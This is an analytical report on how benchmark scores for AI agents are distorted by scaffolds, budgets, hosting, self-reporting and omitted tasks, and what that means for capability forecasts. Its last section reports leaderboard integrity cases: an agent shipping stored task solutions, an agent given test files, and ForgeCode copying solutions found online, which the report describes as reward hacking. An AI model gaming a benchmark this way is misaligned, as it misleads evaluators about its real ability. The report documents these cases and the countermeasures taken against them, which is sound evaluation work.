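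A limit based on human cost allows more tokens as token prices fall, so scores can rise without any improvement in the model. Such a limit is appropriate for forecasting when agents will be able to do a job at a competitive price, but forecasting how fast the backbone models improve requires the same token budgets for old and new models.

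## Separating the model from the agent in leaderboard data

Controlled experiments change only the scaffold or the budget, but on leaderboards the scaffold and the model usually change together. A team builds a new scaffold, runs it on the newest model, and compares the score with a published one for an older scaffold on an older model. If the team credits the whole gain to its scaffold, it includes the improvement that came from the model. Similarly, *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* points out that reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems often omit the information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools and outside knowledge.

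### Comparing a new pair with an old pair

Suppose that someone tested two scaffolds with two models and got these invented scores:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Older scaffold | 40% | 58% |
| Newer scaffold | 46% | 70% |

The newer scaffold's developers publish only two scores, 40% for the older model with the older scaffold and 70% for the newer model with the newer scaffold, and announce a gain of 30 points. But the newer scaffold adds only 6 points with the older model, and the newer model adds 18 with the older scaffold, for a total of 24. The remaining 6 points (70 − 58 − 46 + 40) are an interaction, a gain that appears only when the newer scaffold and the newer model are used together. The scaffold therefore adds 6 points with the older model and 12 with the newer one, not 30. In logits it adds 0.25 and 0.52, so the interaction is not just a product of the percentage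 scale.

If a leaderboard lists an older model with an older scaffold at 40% and a newer model with a newer scaffold at 70%, readers can't work out from those scores how each model would do with the other scaffold. The newer model might score 72% with the older scaffold, and the older model 35% with the newer one, in which case the newer scaffold would be worse with both models.

A forecaster who only wants to know how good the best system is can still use the 70%, because the system did achieve that score. The error comes from reusing the published gain attributed to the scaffold, which is 1.25 on the logit scale. A forecaster who adds that gain to the newer model's 58% in the older scaffold will predict 83% for the new scaffold, when the true score is 70%. The extra 0.73 logits are the model's own improvement counted twice, and equal about half a year of progress at 1.5 logits a year.

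Public scores on SWE-bench Verified fill in a table like this for two early scaffolds. SWE-agent lets the model choose its own steps, while Agentless takes it through a fixed sequence. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports three of the scores below. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025), a study of leaderboard submissions, reports the fourth, 50.8% for Agentless.

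| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 23.2% | 33.6% |
| Agentless | 38.8% | 50.8% |

Changing both the model and the agent raises the score by 27.6 points, and the switch to Agentless accounts for about 60% of that gain. In logits, Agentless's advantage is nearly the same with both models (0.74 and 0.71), so there is almost no interaction between model and agent. But the scores come from separate submissions, not one experiment. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so part of Agentless's lead with that model may come from using the newer version.

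To show that scaffolds still matter for recent models, the survey compares 73.2% in one scaffold with 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent under the heading "Claude Opus 4/4.5". But by its own figures, the first score belongs to Opus 4 and the second to Opus 4.5, so the newer model could explain the whole difference.

### Rival scaffolds on the same model

To compare two scaffolds fairly, researchers can run both on the same model with a similar budget. When they have done this, some claimed gains have mostly disappeared and others have remained.

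*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested modules that let a web agent store workflows and skills from earlier tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the study allowed agents with these modules 10 steps per task and a plain agent 15. The plain agent still used fewer tokens. Much of the modules' advantage disappeared in this comparison, which suggests that they had helped largely by giving the agent more computation. Results on WorkArena, a set of office-software tasks, were more balanced but supported the same conclusion.

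*InterveneBench* (2026), which asks models to design studies of the effects of real policies, found that a system of cooperating agents outperformed a simpler method that used a comparable number of tokens. Across 12 underlying models, the system gained 15–25% over a single direct answer, while sampling six answers and keeping the best gained 6–9%. Extra computation alone could therefore explain perhaps two fifths of the system's gain. The team that built the system also ran the comparison, and may have tuned the system more carefully than the alternative.

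Some gains also depend on which model a team used to develop them. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined instructions improved by automatic trial-and-error search and found that those released by other teams typically helped less on new models than on the model used in the search. But the large gains reappeared in the paper's re-run. For SkillOpt-Lite, one such search method, the reported gains on LiveMathematicianBench were 20 to 37 points, and the released instructions added 27 to 37 points on the three models in the re-run. On SpreadsheetBench, the reported gains were 36 to 45 points, and instructions from a fresh search added 29 to 38.

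The choice of shared model can still affect which scaffold looks better. *GenericAgent* (2026) presents a scaffold of that name and compares it with OpenClaw on SOP-Bench. Both scored 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but OpenClaw led by 95% to 90% with MiniMax M2.7. The round percentages suggest a small set of tasks, so the 5-point lead may come from a single task. The difference in token use is clearer, as OpenClaw used about three times as many tokens as GenericAgent with MiniMax. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code scored only 85% but used the fewest tokens of the three scaffolds.

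These results don't support a standard discount for claimed scaffold gains. A forecaster who has only the diagonal comparison should treat the scaffold's share as unknown rather than as a fixed fraction of the total gain.

### Who submits to SWE-bench, and what they disclose

Martinez and Franch have catalogued every submission to the SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) leaderboards. Their first study covered entries up to July 2025. The update, *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), extends to 18 September 2025 and covers 79 entries on Lite and 133 on Verified, from 77 submitters in total. They searched submission files, papers, blogs and LinkedIn posts for each entry's origin and underlying model.

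Companies make up 58% of the submitters. On Verified, 74 entries come from industry and 42 from universities. Half of the university entries come from one project, in which Princeton University ran its mini-SWE-agent scaffold with 21 models.

The choice of backbone model explains much of an entry's score. The table shows results on Verified for entries that each used a single model family. The GPT-4o row is from the July study.

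| Backbone | Entries | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 27.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5 | 55.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| Not disclosed | 18 | 45.3% | 65.8% |

The median Claude 4 Sonnet entry scored 0.39 logits higher than the median Claude 3.7 Sonnet entry. The best of the ten Claude 4 Sonnet entries scored another 0.30 logits higher, though it was the luckiest or best-tuned of them. Scaffolds therefore mattered too, but the top entries also kept changing models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or an undisclosed model until January 2025, then OpenAI's o1, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with o1, and from May 2025 at least one Claude 4 model. Every entry that scored 71% or more used a Claude 4 model, alone or with others. A line through the record scores therefore compares new pairs of model and scaffold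 with old pairs, just as the diagonal does.

The leaderboards do not require submitters to explain how they got their scores. Even after their wider search, Martinez and Franch could not identify the model behind 18 of the 133 Verified entries. The July study also found 18 such entries, when the leaderboard had only 99, so the later submitters apparently all named their models. Of the 133 entries, 94 used a single model and 21 combined two or more, so nobody can attribute those 21 scores to one model. Ge and colleagues excluded entries with multiple or undisclosed models when they separated model ability from scaffold ability.

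Written descriptions were also uneven. In the July study, the best available description was a scientific article for 40 Verified entries and a blog post for 38, while three entries had no description. Martinez and Franch add that submitters may try several models and submit only the best result. This selection would make a scaffold look stronger than it is with a typical model.

Princeton's mini-SWE-agent entries avoid most of these problems because they use the same scaffold for strong and weak models. They are the best part of this leaderboard for measuring progress in models. However, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability.

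The mix of scaffolds on a leaderboard can change quickly. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 50 agents at its launch in October 2025 and added 51 more over the next three and a half months, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Of the 23 scaffolds on the whole leaderboard, 17 first appeared with the later agents.

### A regression on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

When enough models appear in more than one scaffold, statistics can partly separate the model's effect on scores from the scaffold's. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried this in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), using HAL's data on 18 models in specialist and generalist scaffolds.

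Their regression has three steps. They first convert each score into logits and predict it from the cost of the run and the benchmark:

logit(score) = a + b·log(price) + benchmark effect + error

The first regression predicts scores from price and a separate constant for each benchmark, so agents don't look better just because their benchmark is easy. Its adjusted R² is 0.519. Roughly speaking, price and benchmark explain 52% of the variation in scores, after a correction for the number of variables. A second regression adds a constant for each model, and a third replaces the model constants with one for each scaffold. These two are then compared by how much each raises the adjusted R² above that of the first.

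Scaffolds raised the adjusted R² more than models did. Gundlach and colleagues got a similar result when they added models and scaffolds one after the other, in either order, because the two explain mostly separate parts of the variation. They call the work a first pass and note that Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis under their guidance.

The regression already includes price, and stronger models usually cost more, so it attributes some of a strong model's advantage to price. The model constants show only whether a model does better or worse than expected for its price. The result therefore does not mean that scaffolds matter more than models for agent performance, and Gundlach and colleagues describe their finding as one about price-performance. Price also depends partly on the scaffold, since a scaffold that lets an agent repeat failed steps makes the run more expensive.

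The regression also fits scaffolds more flexibly than models. Most specialist scaffolds run on only one benchmark, so a specialist's constant can match its average advantage there exactly. Each model has a single constant for all the benchmarks, so if it is excellent at web browsing and poor at scientific programming, the constant captures only the average and the difference counts as unexplained variation. A fairer test would let model effects vary by benchmark too, but that would take more data than two scaffolds per benchmark can provide.

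Any such comparison also depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample. Suppose model abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit and scaffold abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5. Models then account for 80% of their combined variance (1/1.25). If the researchers had picked only models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the models' share would be 26% with the same scaffolds.

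*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result with a very different sample. It covers more than 25,000 runs of three models across eight scientific domains. Every model ran in both of the study's scaffolds, so neither scaffold had the advantage of better models. The models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

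Differences between the samples can explain much of this disagreement. The three models included GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, which differ greatly in ability. The two scaffolds, ReAct and a structured way of calling tools, were both simple general loops. HAL instead compares a general scaffold with specialized ones, and controlled experiments have also found large effects in that comparison. Both percentages depend on the models and scaffolds sampled, so a forecaster should not use either one to divide past progress between models and scaffolds.

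Gundlach and colleagues measured every specialist in HAL's data against a single generalist scaffold, and they point out that a weaker baseline would have made the specialists look far better. They also had too little data over time to say whether scaffolds have improved. Their regression shows that offsets between scaffolds are large, but not whether they grow over time, so it can't show whether they bias the slope of a trend used in forecasts.

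### Changes of rank and cost

The HAL data also show how much a ranking can depend on the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is (τ + 1)/2. On GAIA, τ between the two scaffolds' rankings was 0.17, so a pair kept its order about 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. No model kept the same rank. The ranking changed much less on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming.

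Some of the rank changes on GAIA are luck. HAL mostly ran each agent once, and with 165 questions a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is enough to reverse the order of models with close scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, model rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively related, but that comparison covers only Claude models because Claude Code ran no others there.

Ndzomga's results seem to contradict this, but both findings can be true. Ndzomga used HAL and Terminal-Bench data to test whether agents' results on a subset of tasks can predict their results on the full benchmark, not whether a model that ranks first in one scaffold will rank first in another. Predicted rankings stayed accurate even for agents whose scaffold was absent from the data used to make the predictions. In the least favourable test, the best method of selecting tasks still put about 90%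 of pairs of agents in the right order.

Ndzomga's predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. The best R² was 0.90 when other agents with the same scaffold could be in the data and 0.65 when the scaffold was new. This is often acceptable for choosing the better of two agents, but a trend forecast uses the actual scores.

Differences in cost can be even larger. In the strongest cases Gundlach and colleagues found, including on CORE-Bench Hard, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal about two years of algorithmic progress. But these comparisons use the cheapest run that reaches a given accuracy with each scaffold, so the two runs may use different models. They are useful for a buyer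 who can choose both the model and the scaffold, but they don't show how much changing the scaffold alone would save.

The effects of models and scaffolds can be separated more reliably when more models have been run in the same scaffolds. Ge and colleagues tested their estimates of model ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the benchmark's team had run every model in Terminus 2. The estimates from all scaffolds correlated at 0.974 with those from the Terminus 2 runs alone. This high correlation is partly expected, because the full data included the Terminus 2 runs and the average model had results in only two other scaffolds. The check also covers only the estimates for models, not the rougher ones for scaffolds.

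### One model name, several systems

Two runs that list the same backbone model may not use the same system. Anyone with enough hardware can host a model whose weights are public, and many evaluators rent access from such hosts. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score differed between hosts, by more for some models than for others.

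Many of the differences came from faults in the service, not from the model. Some hosts refused requests because they had received too many. Others returned empty or shortened answers, or enforced a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how long GPT-OSS 120B should reason got lost between OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, and Amazon Bedrock. The model then performed the same at its low, medium and high settings, so a chart with an entry for each would have shown the same configuration three times.

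Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after several attempts as wrong answers. It normally removes such errors before publishing its own benchmark results, so the test shows the differences that a careless evaluator would get. Some of these differences may also be noise, because GPT-OSS scored from 74% to 80% under different prompts and settings, and even that range was not statistically significant with so few questions.

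The interface an evaluator uses to connect to a model can also affect its benchmark score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, which Epoch AI contrasts with the older standard that most hosts support. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and that standard. Both figures are self-reported, but 23 points is larger than most of the scaffold effects in controlled experiments, and a leaderboard that lists only the model and the scaffold would not show the difference.

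Hosts can also save memory through quantization, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision and can make the model worse. Outsiders have trouble detecting this. According to Epoch AI, they need a correctly configured copy of the model to compare with, knowledge of the host's software, and control over settings such as the random seed, which not every host allows. They can't make the comparison for a closed model because they have no copy.

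A company can also put new weights behind an unchanged name or web address. Dated identifiers such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" reduce this risk, and Ríos-García and colleagues give them for both of their closed models. Martinez and Franch did not record model sizes or minor versions, so their row for Qwen3 may combine models of different strength. In a trend, a change of weights is hardest to notice when someone re-runs an old model. If the name now leads to better weights but the chart still uses the original release date, the early scores are too high and the fitted trend shows slower progress than there was.

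## What self-reported scores disclose and whether they survive a re-run

The scores in a model's release announcement usually come from its developer. Before using them in a trend, a forecaster needs to know how the developer ran each benchmark and whether anyone else would get the same result.

### What earlier papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored the papers behind eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, in which a model answers directly without taking actions. They began the study after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading and still couldn't tell which report to cite.

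The audit has five fields. In each field, a paper gets 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Its overall score is the average of the fields that apply.

| Field | What a reader should be able to find | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, set of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
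| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reports the cost of running the model on its tasks. AgentBench comes closest, with a count of calls to the model. The scaffold field, which only agent papers have, raises their average slightly, from 0.36, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite. The gap between agent papers and the others comes from cost, benchmark identity and failures.

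One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and some of the scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both name the sampling method and the number of attempts but leave out the date and the software that ran the open models, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might move two or three scores. Moving three of the agent papers' scores by half a point each would change their average by less than 0.04, so the gap to the static papers would remain.

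These papers introduce benchmarks, but most of the scores in a trend come from later announcements and leaderboards, which is a more serious limit for forecasters. Kapoor and colleagues checked what results earlier work had reported for the models on their own leaderboard. They had nine models, some at two effort levels, for a total of twelve settings. Across the seven benchmarks where their leaderboard is not the official one, that makes 84 combinations of setting and benchmark. Earlier work had run an agent for 34 of them, had tested the model without any scaffold for 10, and had nothing for the other 40. The existing results rarely used the same scaffold, so only two of the nine benchmarks allowed a like-for-like comparison of four or more of these models.

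### Three announcements from September 2026

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each released a model in the first days of September 2026. The table compares the details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

| | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Meta (Muse Spark 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Claude Code for Terminal-Bench 4.0, mini-SWE-agent for ProgramBench, none named for SWE-bench Pro | Its own for ARC-AGI-3, none named for Terminal-Bench 4.0 | None named |
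| Budget | Maximum effort by default, no six-hour limit on ProgramBench | Best score at any effort level, no six-hour limit on ExploitGym | Maximum effort |
| Attempts | Average of 5 per task by default, 15 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | One and four on SRE-Bench, otherwise mostly not given | Not given |
| Tasks | 34 of 200 left out of ProgramBench | Offline subset of OSWorld 2.0 | No omissions listed |

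Anthropic gives the most detail, but not for every benchmark. It reports the scaffold, the effort level, the number of runs (990) and the standard error for Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only the average over five trials for DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks.

Meta publishes its methods in a separate document. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta ran its own model on DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. Meta's April document for the first Muse Spark described a SWE-bench scaffold with two tools and averages over 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on SWE-bench Pro. So a forecaster should look for such a document before concluding that a developer has disclosed nothing.

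Details about how a benchmark was run can change how a reader interprets a lead. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, fails an agent that edits files outside its task. OpenAI reports 64.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which it ran with an added instruction to avoid unrelated clean-up and excess test files. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Claude Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but its published score of 63.6% comes from a run without it. The instruction could easily account for GPT-6 Astra's 0.9-point lead.

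They can also change the apparent speed of progress. On a new version of ExploitBench, which tests whether agents can exploit recent browser flaws, OpenAI reports 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 2.4 logits. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the 5.5% is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Measured from that score, the gain is 1.6 logits, so the limit on the older model may account for a third of the apparent gain.

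In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared that week's tables and found that they mix developers' own runs with scores copied from rivals and leaderboards. Some scores for the same model differ widely between tables. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta lists them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Marie suspects that the runs differed in benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budget or scoring.

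A forecaster who combined the two tables would get a contradictory ranking. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, and Anthropic reports 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, so Muse Spark appears to lead by 18 points. But Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, and Opus 5 is behind Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's, which suggests that Fable 5.1 should rank above Muse Spark.

OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, has a similar discrepancy with a known cause. Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, and that OpenAI's own figure comes from the subset of tasks that works offline.

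Announcements can also change after publication. Vellum's copy of OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's own figure. OpenAI's page now lists 44.5%, the public leaderboard's figure.

### Self-reported scores beside independent ones

The next table pairs developers' scores with independent ones. Anthropic published the leaderboard's figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5 next to its own. The leaderboard's figure for Fable 5.1 and the scores for the two oldest models appeared earlier. For ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents in unfamiliar game-like environments, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts OpenAI's figure with one "from those who measure it".

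| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Independent score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, SWE-bench Verified | 57.6% (Agentless) | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | +24.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% (Claude Code, 15 trials) | 51.8% (Claude Code, 5 trials) | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% (Claude Code, 15 trials) | 44.5% (Claude Code, 5 trials) | −2.5 |
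| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 29.0% (Claude Code, 12 trials) | 30.0% (Claude Code, 3 trials) | −1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench-Science | 24.7% (Claude Code, 10 trials) | 21.4% (Claude Code, 3 trials) | +3.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% (Claude Code, 15 trials) | 57.9% (public leaderboard) | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% (two settings changed) | 63% | +36.9 |

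In the four comparisons where Anthropic and the leaderboard both used Claude Code, Anthropic's score is sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and the gaps average 0.1 points. Anthropic puts the standard error of its own scores at about 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, so chance can explain all four gaps. Anthropic published its score for Fable 5.1 without a corresponding leaderboard score, and the leaderboard now lists the model 2.1 points higher.

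The widest gaps are between runs with known differences in configuration. DeepSeek and Epoch AI used different scaffolds. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI used its own scaffold, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", and says the changes do not target this benchmark. The changes are a plausible cause of the 37-point gap, but confirming this would require running GPT-6 Astra with only those settings changed.

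The gap for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain, because the benchmark's team used OpenAI's own scaffold. A difference in computing resources may explain it, since resource limits alone moved scores by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic says version 4.0 largely fixed the sensitivity to time and resources, and that the scaffold now matters less. This would fit the smaller gaps on version 4.0, although all of those come from one developer's models.

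Rival developers sometimes re-run each other's models. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI obtained 58.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic had reported 62.1%), 60.9% for Fable 5 (63.3%) and 56.4% for Opus 5 (59.8%). OpenAI graded the answers with GPT-5.4, adjusted the scores for length, and let Opus 5 answer where Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI's scores are 2 to 4 points lower than Anthropic's, but the order of the models is the same. Either set can therefore be used to compare the three models, but mixing the two sets could reverse their order.

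The public leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are a weaker check on developers' scores because both run models with a common scaffold. SWE-bench gives the models only a command line and does not tune the set-up for higher scores. Anthropic reports 81.2% for Fable 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro but does not say which scaffold it used. A lower score on Scale AI's leaderboard could therefore be due to the scaffold, so it would not show that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

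### Leaving out faulty tasks

Developers have often left out SWE-bench Verified tasks that would not run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before returning to all 500 for later models. Epoch AI itself uses 484. Typical problems are conflicting software versions and tests that need a network connection.

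These omissions usually have a tiny effect on the score, though they can look like a way to raise it. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks in the SWE-bench team's run and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out. At a rate of 1.5 logits a year, that difference equals about one day of progress.

A forecaster can calculate the largest possible effect from the number of tasks. If a developer reports a success rate s on n of the 500 tasks, the rate on all 500 must lie between

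s × n/500 and s × n/500 + (500 − n)/500

A score of 75% on 477 tasks is equivalent to between 71.6% on the full set, if the model would fail every omitted task, and 76.2%, if it would solve them all. Even the lower limit would shift a forecast by only about six weeks. The real effect should be smaller, since at least one model in the SWE-bench team's runs has solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omitted.

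Scores need more careful comparison when more tasks are left out. Anthropic excluded 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks because the original programs failed too many of the tests. It also removed the six-hour limit and ignored individual tests that the original program failed. Anthropic's 87.6% for Fable 5.1 can be compared with its 85.4% for Opus 5 on the same set, but not with scores on all 200 tasks.

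### Unverified or inflated

A score is inflated if it is higher than the same configuration would average in new runs. Many unverified scores are probably accurate, and the matched runs of the Claude models show that self-reported scores can hold up well.

Muse Spark 1.3's 75.4% on DeepSWE was unverified when Meta announced it. The score came from the model's "max reasoning" version, which, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), was to be released later. Outsiders could test only a lower setting. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that this setting scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1's 66. That result comes from a different configuration and a different test, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 75.4%.

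The public DeepSWE leaderboard is a good place to check Meta's score. According to Epoch AI, every model there runs in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold Meta used, and attempts the full set of tasks four times. Muse Spark 1.3 was not listed on 4 September, when the leading models had 74%. With 113 tasks, a score near 75% has a sampling error of about 4 points, so Meta's score is unsurprising, though its lead is unproven. Tenten's first article on the launch described the score as a third-party leaderboard result, which Tenten later corrected. A forecaster who collects scores from news articles can easily lose track of who produced them.

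Choosing which results to report can inflate a score. SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark that its makers run themselves, warns that developers may publish only their best run, or report the success rate over several attempts as if it came from one. OpenAI says it reports its highest score across all effort levels. If five levels were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest would on average be 1.2 points too high. Cheating and faulty grading can also raise scores, and a re-run with the same grader may repeat both.

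Inflated self-reported scores are most likely to distort a trend when only the most recent scores are self-reported, because independent testers have not yet evaluated the newest models. GPT-5.5's gap of 4.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 0.38 logits. If only the newest of the five scores in the worked example were that much too high, the fitted slope would be 1.65 logits a year instead of 1.5. The forecast would move back once an independent score replaced the developer's.

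### When the independent run is too low

Independent testers can also get a model's score wrong, usually because their setup keeps the model from performing as well as it can. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified evaluation, including the test environments and token limits. When it re-ran key models, their scores rose significantly, which showed that the earlier results had understated what those models could do. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out the earlier results.

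Kapoor and colleagues found several ways an independent run can fail without an obvious error. At first, they could not use GPT-5's reasoning settings through LiteLLM, the software they used to connect to different companies' models. OpenAI also removed a setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds. A tester who missed such a fault would record it as the model's failure.

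A common scaffold removes some of the differences between testers, but it may not suit every model. SWE-rebench's team acknowledges that tuning for a particular model could raise its score, and accepts this to keep a common baseline. The scaffold can also change between releases. Before version 2.0, mini-SWE-agent read commands from the model's text. It now uses tool calls, and the SWE-bench team warns that scores from the two methods are not necessarily comparable.

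Outside testers may also face restrictions that developers do not. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work. Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Most outsiders can test only Fable, so a forecast of the underlying model's capability based on their scores would start about 5 points too low.

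Testers must also choose how to score refusals. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), older Claude models took over when Fable 5.1 refused a task, which happened in 23 of 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score is 85.0% if those attempts count normally and 79.0% if they all count as failures. The difference is 16 successful attempts in which another model did part of the work. The higher score is more relevant to users whose software switches models automatically, while the lower one measures what Fable 5.1 does alone with its safeguards on.

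An independent score that is too low can distort a trend more than a moderately inflated one. DeepSeek R1-0528's two scores are 1.0 logit apart. If a tester understated only the newest model's score in the worked example by that much, the fitted slope would fall from 1.5 to 1.1 logits a year.

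## Audits of leaderboard submissions and graders

Re-running an agent may repeat cheating or a grading error instead of revealing it. To find such problems, auditors read the log of what the agent did in each attempt and check how the grading code scored that attempt.

### The Terminal-Bench cases

In early September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it first on the original Terminal-Bench. Most tasks had a five-minute time limit, but OpenBlock had set every limit to 30 minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this gave the agent more time on 75 of the 80 tasks and less on three. The benchmark's team replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new run. OpenBlock said it had not known that changing the limits counted as cheating, and the team believed it had acted in good faith.

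The day after the team published its notice, OB-1 was back in first place with the correct limits, so the extra time had not decided its rank. Time can matter much more in other comparisons. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re closed a gap of up to 29.9 points between two scaffolds by raising the budget per task. After the OB-1 case, the team clarified its rules on time limits and wrote a checklist for approving submissions.

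A new OB-1 entry appeared on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard on 7 March 2026 and was in first place on 13 March. That day, *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) reported that the agent's software contained stored solutions to benchmark tasks. Monk Z develops a rival agent, but the benchmark's team reached the same conclusion and removed the entry. OpenBlock apologized publicly.

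Terminal-Bench lists two more cases in a 2026 integrity update. In one, QuantFlow's agent Pilot had received the test files for each task during its setup. QuantFlow said this was accidentally left over from the code it used for its own automated testing. The Terminal-Bench team removed Pilot from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

The other case involved ForgeCode, an agent that begins each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several attempts, it found a solution online and copied it into the notes. The team changed the scores of those attempts to zero. Ge and colleagues relied on results from this benchmark when they estimated that ForgeCode's scaffold was 1.26 logits above Terminus 2, so copied solutions may account for some of that gap.

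The update separates reward hacking from cheating. In reward hacking, the model uses a loophole to pass a task without the skill the task should measure, usually by finding the solution online. Such attempts now score zero. In cheating, the submitter alters the benchmark to help the agent or gives the agent information about specific tasks. The team takes down these submissions at once and decides case by case whether the organization may submit again.

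Submitters must now also provide run records for every successful attempt. An AI judge checks all these records for signs of reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its findings. The team said it would publish the judge so that submitters could check their own runs before submitting. The team relies on automatic checks of the settings and on community reports to detect cheating by submitters.

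Even rare cheating can distort a frontier trend. A forecaster who recorded the top score on 13 March would have used OB-1's, even if every other entry on the leaderboard was sound.

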